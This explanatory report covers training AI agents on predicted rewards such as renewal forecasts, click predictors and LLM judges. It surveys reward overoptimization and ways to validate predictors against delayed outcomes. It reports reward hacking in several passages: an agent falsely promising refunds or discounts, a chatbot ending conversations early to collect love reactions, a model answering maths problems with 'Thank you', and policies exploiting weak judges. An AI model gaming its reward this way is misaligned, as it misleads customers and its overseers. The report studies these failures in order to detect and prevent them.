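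The experts named three areas where effects are more likely to reverse: content quality, pricing, and games that charge so aggressively that players leave. Facebook, for example, turned off several content quality rules, including those against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it promoted "trashy" videos less. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

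One participant described how a company can make a good index unreliable by acting on it. Suppose past experiments show that changes that make people more active on day 7 also make them more active on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but the past experiments would no longer be a reason to expect more activity on day 60.

Many participants also doubted indices learned from ordinary records instead of experiments. People with more free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year. Persuading a busy person to log in this week doesn't give her more free time, so it may not make her more likely to be using the service next year. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for such hidden causes. In a 21-month experiment on the number of advertisements at the music service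 Pandora, several methods using ordinary records misjudged the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong.

The surrogate index can also give a false sense of precision. Its smaller standard error, which Athey and colleagues count as an advantage, reflects only the noise in the data, not the error from a failed assumption.

The experts preferred indices learned from many long experiments of the same kind. An index learned from changes to notifications, for example, may mislead when a company changes how it ranks content. Few companies have enough similar experiments, however. The experts also found that the early value of the outcome itself is often a hard predictor to improve on, and that managers trust it more than a complicated index.

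Waiting for the real outcome doesn't always settle the matter. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, explains that subscription services can often see who stayed by the end of an experiment, but that most changes affect retention too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. The usual formula for the number of customers needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / effect²,

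where p is the renewal rate. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With 71% of customers renewing, the support company would need about 2,100 customers per group to detect a gain of 3.5 points, but about 102,000 to detect a gain of half a point.

Chou's solution is to use both measurements:

decision score = a × effect on the early measurement + (1 − a) × effect on the real outcome.

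The best weight *a* is larger when the early measurement has tracked the real outcome well in past experiments. It shrinks towards zero as the experiment grows, because a very large experiment can measure the real outcome precisely.

### An advertising model trained on predicted clicks

Researchers have rewarded language models with predicted clicks since at least 2019, according to the survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023). *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a large-scale test of the idea at Meta. Meta's tool suggests variations on text that an advertiser writes.

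Advertisers had long tested several texts for the same advertisement, keeping the image, title and audience fixed. The researchers paired these texts and trained a reward model to predict which text in each pair had the higher click rate, using the same formula as ordinary preference training. A model trained to predict each text's click rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts.

They then used the reward model to train AdLlama, a version of the language model Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The quantity it learned to maximise was

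predicted score − β × (departure from the original model) − α × (length of the text).

The length penalty was necessary because the model otherwise wrote texts that were too long.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave each of 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative increase of 6.7%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for that increase.

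This is evidence that training on a predicted reward can improve the observed outcome, since the clicks came from people who saw the advertisements. The setting also limited what could go wrong, because the researchers trained against a single reward model built from old data, and no text reached the public unless an advertiser chose it.

Part of the gain may have come from having more ad variations rather than from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 variations on average, compared with 16.8 in the other group. Meta's system favours the variations that perform best, so a larger selection may have improved the results.

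Jiang and colleagues say they used clicks as a stand-in for purchases because purchases are too rare and their rate too noisy. So the experiment doesn't show whether people who clicked on AdLlama's texts bought anything, and a text with exaggerated promises could attract clicks from people who then leave.

### Rewarding predicted sales

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese search company Baidu, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write search advertisements. One reward was the predicted chance that a viewer would click and then convert, meaning take the action the advertiser wants. Other rewards covered length and format, variety, and whether the text was correct, relevant and compliant with advertising rules. The model wrote five texts for each request, and group-relative training compared them.

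In a live test, the share of views that led to a conversion was 9.19% higher, in relative terms, with the fully trained model than with Baidu's older system. A model that had only learned to imitate successful advertisements beat the older system by 5.25%, and the fully trained model beat this imitation model by about 3.7%. Wang and colleagues call their improvement statistically significant, but they don't report how long the test ran or how many people it included.

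They also added the rewards one at a time. The table shows the results after 150 updates.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion | Variety | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| The same, with predicted conversion | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| The same, with variety | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| The same, with semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
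| All rewards, with some penalties applied to individual words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding a reward for predicted conversion rate more than tripled that rate, but the texts became repetitive and less accurate or relevant. The rewards for variety and quality reversed these problems but also removed most of the increase in predicted conversion. Wang and colleagues report a live result only for the finished model, so it's unclear whether the texts with the highest predictions would have sold more. The higher predictions may have come partly from misleading claims that work on real buyers and partly from errors in the predictor.

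Neither Meta nor Baidu reports rewarding a language model with predicted retention or with revenue over several months. Jiang and colleagues suggest that their method could train customer-support agents, but the measurements they propose (resolution rates, satisfaction scores and response times) are also all available early. The support company's plan to train on predicted renewals therefore goes beyond what either experiment tested, though other companies may have tried it without publishing results.

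### Outcomes that arrive within hours

Some products don't need a forecast because users react immediately. A coding assistant can record within seconds whether a programmer accepts its suggestion, and a product with many users can collect enough of these reactions in a few hours to update its model. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) uses click rates from live advertisements, with a human-written text as the baseline.

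Even for clicks, a predictor can save a lot of traffic. By the formula above, detecting a difference between click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% takes about 93,000 views of each text. A reward model can score thousands of new texts without showing any of them to the public.

Clicks, accepted suggestions and replies arrive quickly enough to train on within hours. It takes days to find out whether a customer reopens a support ticket, and travel companies wait longer because people seldom book trips. Retention takes even longer to measure. Sigerson and colleagues report that when a social network changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. At Pandora, some effects of changing the number of advertisements were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

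The support company can observe within hours whether the customer writes back to complain. It could use her silence as an observed reward, but the agent could also earn that reward by falsely promising her a refund.

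## What training does to a predictor's accuracy

The support company's renewal predictor may be accurate on old conversations but less accurate on the agent's replies after training. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, and those are the replies a predictor is most likely to overrate.

### How selection picks out errors

Suppose 100 draft replies have true values that average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The predictor gives each reply

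score = true value + error,

where the errors also average 0, have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the true values. If both are normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normally distributed numbers is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring reply looks about 3.5 better than average. Errors cause half the variation in scores, so half of that lead is error, and the reply is really only about 1.8 better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which here becomes

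expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

A test on all 100 replies would show no bias, because the errors average zero. The predictor also ranks its highest-scoring replies less accurately than replies in general. The correlation between scores and true values is 0.71 across all replies but about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores, because those scores differ little while the true values still vary.

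This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Selecting by score still helps, since a random reply would be worth 0 and a perfect predictor would find one worth 2.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects the estimate. In the example, the developer would halve every score. This would remove the overestimate but keep the scores in the same order, so the developer would still choose the same reply.

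The damage is much worse if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score, whatever its quality. Almost every reply that scores about 10 will contain the phrase, and those replies will be no better than average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings the expected true value back to the average of unselected work. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, the expected true value keeps rising as long as true values have no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case,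 in which errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true values. Among the top scores, a higher score then goes with a lower true value.

Kwa and colleagues found that the score distributions of two reward models mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched directly for text that one of the models would score extremely highly, they found only modest gains. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the errors were light-tailed. Real errors are also probably not independent of true values. A renewal forecast can't exceed 1, so its errors can't be unlimited in size, but a forecast of revenue or citations has no such limit.

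### The true score rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues studied how the true score changes as training continues. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores. They used this model to label the better answer in each of 90,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, either by choosing the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

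The score from the small model kept rising, but the score from the large one rose and then fell. Two curves fitted the large model's score well:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in true score over the starting policy, and d is the distance from that policy, measured as the square root of the *KL divergence*. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the new policy's answers. The constant α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Each method has its own α and β.

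For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true gain from choosing the best of n answers peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score began to fall later. The true score peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

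### Evidence from newer models

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured judges' errors before and during training. He trained small language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them with the verdict of a judge, a language model that didn't see the correct answer. He calibrated each judge's threshold so that it approved 80% of the untrained models' correct answers. The table shows the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

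| Source of the reward | AUROC before training | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, updates 101–150 | Test problems solved, before | Test problems solved, after 150 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 54% | 91% | 61% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 36% | 78% | 61% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |
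| Correct answers | – | – | – | 61% | 65% |

Even the best judge approved more than twice as large a share of wrong answers as before training. One wrong answer it approved was right at every step except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Training on the correct answers improved the model, so the judges caused the lack of progress. A smaller model didn't improve detectably even with correct answers, so the comparison is less clear there. But with one judge, OLMo 2 1B, the smaller model went from solving 33% of problems to solving 2%.

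Judges with better discrimination before training generally held up better in Wang's experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, however, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that more accurate judges usually trained worse writers. They trained judges of creative writing to choose between two stories, either immediately or after reasoning in text. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but the judges that answered immediately trained better writers in seven of eight comparisons.

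With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the writer's quality rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by update 460. With a judge of the same size that answered immediately, it peaked at 961. These are Elo ratings, calculated from wins and losses as in chess, and another language model decided the wins. That model had agreed with readers' votes on 79% of human-written story pairs, so the ratings aren't a reliable measure of what people would prefer. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently. People wrote the test stories, whereas Wang tested his judges on answers from the models he was about to train, and this difference may be part of the explanation.

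Two smaller results show the same gap between reward and accuracy. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the predicted reward for a model answering legal questions rose between updates 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The model had learned to avoid committing to an answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward came from a fixed rule, not a learned predictor, and included partial credit for imperfect answers. The reward held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

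A predictor that depends on the agent itself can fail too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) rewarded models either for being confident or for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Over long training runs, only models specialised in mathematics improved, and only with the majority vote.

Training doesn't always make a predictor less accurate. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward from a judge that had never seen the answer key stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model for all 100 updates. An agent that is stronger or trained for longer might still find errors to exploit.

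### Three causes and what more data can fix

A predictor can lose accuracy in training for three reasons, which often occur together.

| Cause | Example from the support agent | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Selection picks out errors | Two replies are equally good, but one gets a higher forecast by chance | More records of similar work |
| The agent moves to unfamiliar work | The agent writes replies far longer than any the staff wrote | Outcomes of the new kind of work |
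| Training breaks the link between a feature and the outcome | Staff sent follow-up messages mainly to keen customers, who stayed, but the agent sends them to everyone | Outcomes after the agent changes the feature, ideally with random assignment |

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives the usual names for these, from Manheim and Garrabrant's classification: regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart. The arrhythmia trial shows how serious a broken link can be. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their true scores mainly to unfamiliar work, because normally distributed errors alone would have slowed the rise in those scores without reversing it. Wang's judges approved many wrong answers before training began, so part of their failure came from selecting existing errors.

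More data of the same kind reliably helps only with selection, by making the errors smaller, and it helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for choosing among answers with normally distributed true values:

gain in true value ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true values, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the chance that a given answer in the data is relevant to a new request. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing M from a thousand to a million raises the limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. Aouad and colleagues also trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true score grew roughly with √(log M), as the theory predicts, although they used the reward models only to select among a fixed model's answers,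 not to train a policy.

Even unlimited old data may not make a predictor accurate on unfamiliar work. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model that can't reproduce people's preferences exactly has to trade accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others. Training on the old policy's answers makes the model most accurate where those answers are common, but the new policy's answers need a different trade-off. A broken link is even harder to repair with old records, because they show which customers received follow-up messages but not what those messages achieved.

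### Staying close and penalising disagreement

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

training reward = predicted reward − λ × KL divergence,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This should keep the agent's work similar to the predictor's training data. Gao and colleagues found that it didn't raise the true score at any given distance. It only made the policy settle closer to the start, much as if they had stopped training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

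The penalty also fails against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the starting policy produces a reply that the predictor overrates by 10,000 points once in a million attempts. If training raises that to once in 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy enough tails, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward without doing better work, while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy.

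Another remedy is to train several predictors and subtract a penalty from their average forecast when they disagree. Suppose three predictors give reply A forecasts of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50, and reply B forecasts of 0.76, 0.75 and 0.74. Reply A has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.75, but subtracting the standard deviation of the forecasts lowers A to 0.59 and B only to 0.74. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied groups of reward models as a defence against overoptimization. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that, in a summarisation task, training on the average of several models eventually reduced the true score, and that adding a penalty for disagreement prevented this.

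The penalty can also discourage good work that is unusual. It does nothing about errors that the predictors share, and predictors trained on the same renewal records probably share many. If all three have learned to associate follow-up messages with renewals, they will agree about a reply that offers a follow-up.

### Retraining and stopping early

Retraining the predictor on the new policy's outcomes deals with unfamiliar work directly. Gao and colleagues extended their curve to k rounds of training, with a new reward model for each round:

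R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining adds βd log k to the true score, so going from one round to two raises the score as much as going from two to four. The formula applies when α and β stay the same in every round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds, again using a larger reward model in place of people. The gap between predicted and true scores narrowed with each round, but only slightly after the third. Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data. Restarting from the original policy each time also worked better, because a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover when trained with a better one.

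The support company would have to wait 90 days for each of three rounds of retraining after its first predictor. Corrections can come much faster when an experiment takes minutes, as with the anchor outcomes in World Model RL.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid collecting new outcomes. They retrained the reward model on the old comparisons but gave more weight to answers that the new policy was more likely to write:

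weight of a comparison = probability of its two answers under the new policy / probability under the old policy.

In a summarisation task, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% with the full method. That method reweighted the comparisons and also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In single runs, changing the KL penalty alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so most of the gain may not have come from reweighting. To reduce noise, the researchers also raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a comparison that was a million times more likely under the new policy counted at most 1.4% more. Even with full weights, the predictor couldn't learn about invented discounts if none of the old conversations contained one.

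The simplest remedy is to stop training before the true score falls. Stopping at the right moment would have kept the story writer's rating at 803 instead of 501. But the predicted reward doesn't reveal that moment, because it can keep rising after the true score starts to fall. It did so in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, and when a model trained on step scores began answering mathematics problems with "Thank you."

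In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge had become clearly easier to fool before the model's accuracy on its training problems peaked, so a rise in the judge's errors isn't a reliable signal to stop training either. The developer therefore needs some true outcomes during training to know when to stop.

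## Checking a predictor against outcomes that arrive late

The support company can check its renewal predictor by saving each forecast, recording after 90 days whether the customer is still subscribed, and comparing the two. With each forecast, it also saves the date, the predictor's full input, and the versions of the agent and predictor in use. If the forecasts were wrong, the company corrects the predictor or stops using it as a reward.

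### Results for an older agent

Suppose the company releases a new version of the agent every 30 days, each trained further on the predictor's forecasts.

| Version | In use | Outcomes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days 0–29 | Days 90–119 |
| 2 | Days 30–59 | Days 120–149 |
| 3 | Days 60–89 | Days 150–179 |
| 4 | Days 90–119 | Days 180–209 |

By the time version 1's first outcomes arrive, the company has already released three newer versions. If version 2 learns to promise discounts that the company won't give, the company can't confirm the problem from lost renewals before day 120. By then, it will have trained versions 3, 4 and 5 on the same faulty forecasts.

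The saved forecasts can still show how quickly the predictor is losing accuracy. Suppose the company keeps one copy of the predictor unchanged and finds that it overestimated renewals by 1 point for version 1, 3 points for version 2 and 6 points for version 3. The company should expect a larger error for version 4. Releasing a new version only every 90 days would also help, because the first outcomes would be just one version out of date.

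### Backtests and information from the future

A faster check is a *backtest*, in which the predictor forecasts past cases using only what was known at the time. To test the predictor as of 30 June, the company can train it only on conversations up to 1 April, because later ones had no 90-day outcome yet. It then tests the predictor on conversations from July onwards and repeats the process with later dates. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends similar gaps between training and test data, and similar rolling tests.

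Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call waiting for real outcomes the gold standard, because later information can enter a backtest in several ways, including through the choice of questions. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question already has an answer can deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date.

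Search tools can also return information from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January–September 2024 and found a page, supposedly from January, that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. Company records can also include later changes. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A customer record exported today may contain notes that staff added after the conversation, so the company needs a copy saved on the day of the forecast.

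The predictor's underlying language model may also have read about the outcome in training. This is unlikely for one customer's renewal but a serious risk for citations. Training data may include material from after the developer's stated cutoff, so Paleka and colleagues suggest testing on events after the model's release.

Researchers often look for memorised outcomes by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that this comparison can mislead. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none of the answers could have been memorised. Four models still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because models know more about events close to their cutoff.

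Zhang and Stadie offer two better tests. A model's general knowledge becomes outdated gradually, so a sudden rise in error exactly at the training cutoff suggests that it memorised earlier outcomes. Researchers can also subtract the change in score of a similar model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. Even partial memory of an outcome distorts scores. Suppose an event happened, and a model with no memory of it would have forecast 0.6, giving a squared error of 0.16. If partial memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

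### Successes that haven't happened yet

Online advertisers have long dealt with late outcomes, because someone who clicks on an advertisement today may buy the product weeks later. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, about 59% of conversions happened within a day of the click and the rest were spread over the following month. An advertiser who labelled every click after one day would count about 41% of eventual conversions as failures, but one who waited 30 days would train on stale data.

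*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) adds a second model that predicts the delay between a click and a conversion. A click without a conversion counts as a failure if more time has passed than the predicted delay. Otherwise it is too early to tell, and the click stays out of the training data.

The same reasoning gives a probability for each unfinished case. Suppose the support agent also sells an upgrade, which 20% of customers buy within 30 days, with the same delays as in the Criteo data. By Bayes' rule, a customer who hasn't bought yet will still do so with probability

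pL / (1 − p + pL),

where p is the overall chance of buying and L is the share of purchases that take longer than the time elapsed so far. After one day, L is 0.41 and the probability is about 9%. The company can therefore count such a customer as 0.09 of a success instead of a complete failure.

Training on early labels may harm a predictor's rankings less than its probabilities. On the Criteo data, *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) found that a classifier trained on the earliest labels had an AUROC only about two points lower than one trained on final outcomes. But if 41% of successes are missing from the labels, the probabilities learned from them will be about 41% too low on average.

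Newer methods use early results without treating them as final. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) divides the wait into several periods and waits until each one ends before counting a missing conversion as a failure for that period. *TWICE* (2026) trains its conversion model after a short wait and uses later conversions only to update its model of delays. Training an agent can make a delay model wrong. If the new agent presses customers to upgrade immediately, more of its sales will come on the first day, and a correction based on the old delays will predict later sales that never happen.

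With renewals, failures are known before successes. A customer can cancel on any day but counts as staying only on day 90, so on day 60 every known outcome is a cancellation. The company should group conversations by date and score each group only when all its customers have reached day 90. Even then, a customer who renewed may later get a refund. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) uses separate waiting periods for purchases and refunds. If a customer has a 0.8 chance of renewing and, after renewing, a 0.1 chance of getting a refund, the chance of a lasting renewal is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

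### Replies that were never sent

If the agent always sends the draft with the highest forecast, the company never learns how customers would have responded to the other three. The data for AdLlama had a similar gap, because a text that no advertiser selects has no click rate.

The company could send a randomly chosen draft in 5% of conversations, after removing any drafts with false promises. With 10,000 conversations a month, that is 500 conversations. About half of these customers will receive one of the two drafts with the higher forecasts, and the rest will receive one of the two with the lower forecasts. If the predictor ranks drafts correctly, the first group should renew more often. This tests the ranking ability that group-relative training depends on, but one month's data can reliably reveal only a difference in renewal rates of more than about eight percentage points.

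Random choice also keeps the comparison fair when customers leave for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a competitor's price cut. To judge the agent as a whole, the company can keep a random group of customers on the old version. If renewals fall equally in both groups, the new agent probably isn't the cause.

### How many outcomes are enough

The number of resolved cases needed to estimate a percentage is

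n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²,

where p is the true share and the margin is half the width of a 95% confidence interval. For an accuracy near 50% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 384. A margin of 1 point takes about 9,600 cases.

Checking calibration takes more data than checking the average. If the company sorts forecasts into ten bands and wants a margin of error of 5 points in each, it may need up to 3,840 cases. The formula also assumes independent cases, so 384 conversations with 100 customers provide less information than 384 with different customers.

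### Correcting an average with a few outcomes

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many forecasts with a few real outcomes to estimate an average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the formula

corrected average = average of all forecasts − (average forecast on resolved cases − average outcome on resolved cases).

Suppose the company has 10,000 forecasts that average 0.62. It also has outcomes for 200 other conversations, where the forecasts averaged 0.60 but 52% of customers stayed. Those 200 forecasts were 0.08 too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54.

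The 95% confidence interval extends either side of this estimate by

1.96 × √(variance of (forecast − outcome) / n + variance of forecasts / N),

where n is the number of resolved cases and N is the number of other forecasts. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are well calibrated apart from being 0.08 too high, the margin is 6.4 points. Using the 200 outcomes alone would give a margin of 6.9 points, so the forecasts add little. With a standard deviation of 0.4, which would require a much better predictor, the margin falls to 4.2 points.

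Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the method reduced the number of labels needed in real data by varying amounts. They needed 21 labelled plots of land instead of 35 to show that the Amazon had lost forest, and 764 labelled cases instead of 900 for a study of gene activity in yeast. A later version of the method, *PPI++* (2023), automatically sets how much weight to give the forecasts, so poor ones count for less.

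The basic method works with any predictor if the resolved cases are a random sample from the same population as the rest and the predictor wasn't trained on them. The support company can't easily meet the first condition because, on day 90, its resolved cases come from version 1 of the agent, while the forecasts it wants to correct are for version 4. If version 4 has learned to exploit the predictor, the forecasts for it may be 0.20 too high instead of 0.08.

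Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to two kinds of change. The first is a known change in the mix of cases, which they handle by reweighting the resolved cases to match. This would work if version 4 served more new customers than version 1, but not if the same reply now led to fewer renewals. The second is a change in how common each outcome is. They used labelled images from 2013 to correct a count of plankton in 2014, when the share of plankton was different. This correction relies on plankton looking much the same from one year to the next. Conversations with customers who stay may differ between versions, because training changes what the agent writes.

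The correction also doesn't improve the ranking of individual rollouts, because subtracting 0.08 from every forecast leaves all group-relative advantages unchanged. The method can therefore help the company estimate how well an agent is doing, but it can't repair the reward. Anchor outcomes that arrive during training are meant to do that.

### A published check at Meta

Few developers publish checks of this kind. One of the most detailed is in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Meta trained a model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's reply with a heart (a "love reaction"). About 0.1% of replies receive one.

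Han and colleagues first tested the predictor on ten versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained directly on it. For each version, they compared the average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in love reactions in a live test. The correlation was 0.95, but with only ten versions the 95% confidence interval was wide, from roughly 0.80 to 0.99. They concluded that the predictor could be used, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less.

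They then trained two new versions partly on the predicted reaction and randomly assigned users to one of them or to an otherwise identical baseline. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

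The real reactions rose, so the predictor was still useful after training. But users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and the chatbot learned to end conversations early. In one example, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The earlier test on ten versions did not reveal this problem because none of them had been trained to raise the predicted score.

Even with a million prompts per version, the 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase is wide, from about 0.7% to 19%. The sample-size formula gives about 384,000 replies for estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value.

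Han and colleagues chose love reactions partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. That is a correlation, and they don't report whether training on the predicted reaction improved retention, which they say can be much harder to model. Their study is therefore encouraging evidence about using predicted love reactions as a reward, but the support company doesn't plan to use that reward.

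### Rewards that outsiders cannot re-run

Outside researchers usually can't repeat such checks. Ding and colleagues' survey of research agents found that developers had released code for 83% of the 24 systems examined, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. The survey adds that developers often release an agent and its training data without a reward function that others can run. A reviewer can then test how well the agent performs but can't check whether its reward was sound.

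According to the survey, a reviewer should be able to check separately whether the reward was calculated from what the agent actually did, rather than from a summary of it, and whether the evidence behind the reward was up to date. A reward can pass one check and fail the other, for example when an agent's real search is scored accurately against an outdated answer.

To check a learned predictor, a reviewer would need the exact model, its instructions, any later corrections and the dated forecasts. The support company couldn't publish its customers' conversations, but it could let an independent auditor rerun the predictor on them.

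### What a convincing validation would contain

A convincing validation would test the renewal predictor on conversations from a later period than its training data, after every customer in that period had reached day 90. Some of those conversations must come from an agent trained on the predictor's forecasts, because a predictor that is accurate on conversations handled by staff or older agents may be less accurate on that agent's conversations.

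The company would also need to randomly assign customers to the trained agent or to the same agent without that training, then compare renewals between the two groups. Each customer should keep the same version for all 90 days. Otherwise, someone who wrote again on day 40 might reach a newer version, and the company couldn't attribute her decision to either one. With about 2,100 customers in each group, the company would probably detect a 3.5-point gain. A company with many finished experiments could repeat the comparison across them, as Netflix did and as medical researchers do with drug trials.

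A successful comparison supports the predictor only for that agent, so the company also needs a rule for when to stop using the predictor. It should write the rule before the first outcomes arrive, so that nobody can shape the rule to excuse a disappointing result. For example, it could stop using the predictor if forecasts exceed actual renewals by more than five points, or if drafts with higher forecasts do no better than the others after 2,000 random drafts.

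The rule also has to allow for chance. If a sound predictor has a 5% chance of failing each monthly check, it has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. Requiring two failures in a row reduces this to under 3%, but it also keeps a faulty reward in use for another month.

Retiring the predictor doesn't undo the training it has already influenced. The company therefore needs to keep the last version of the agent whose renewals it has checked, so that it can restore that version.
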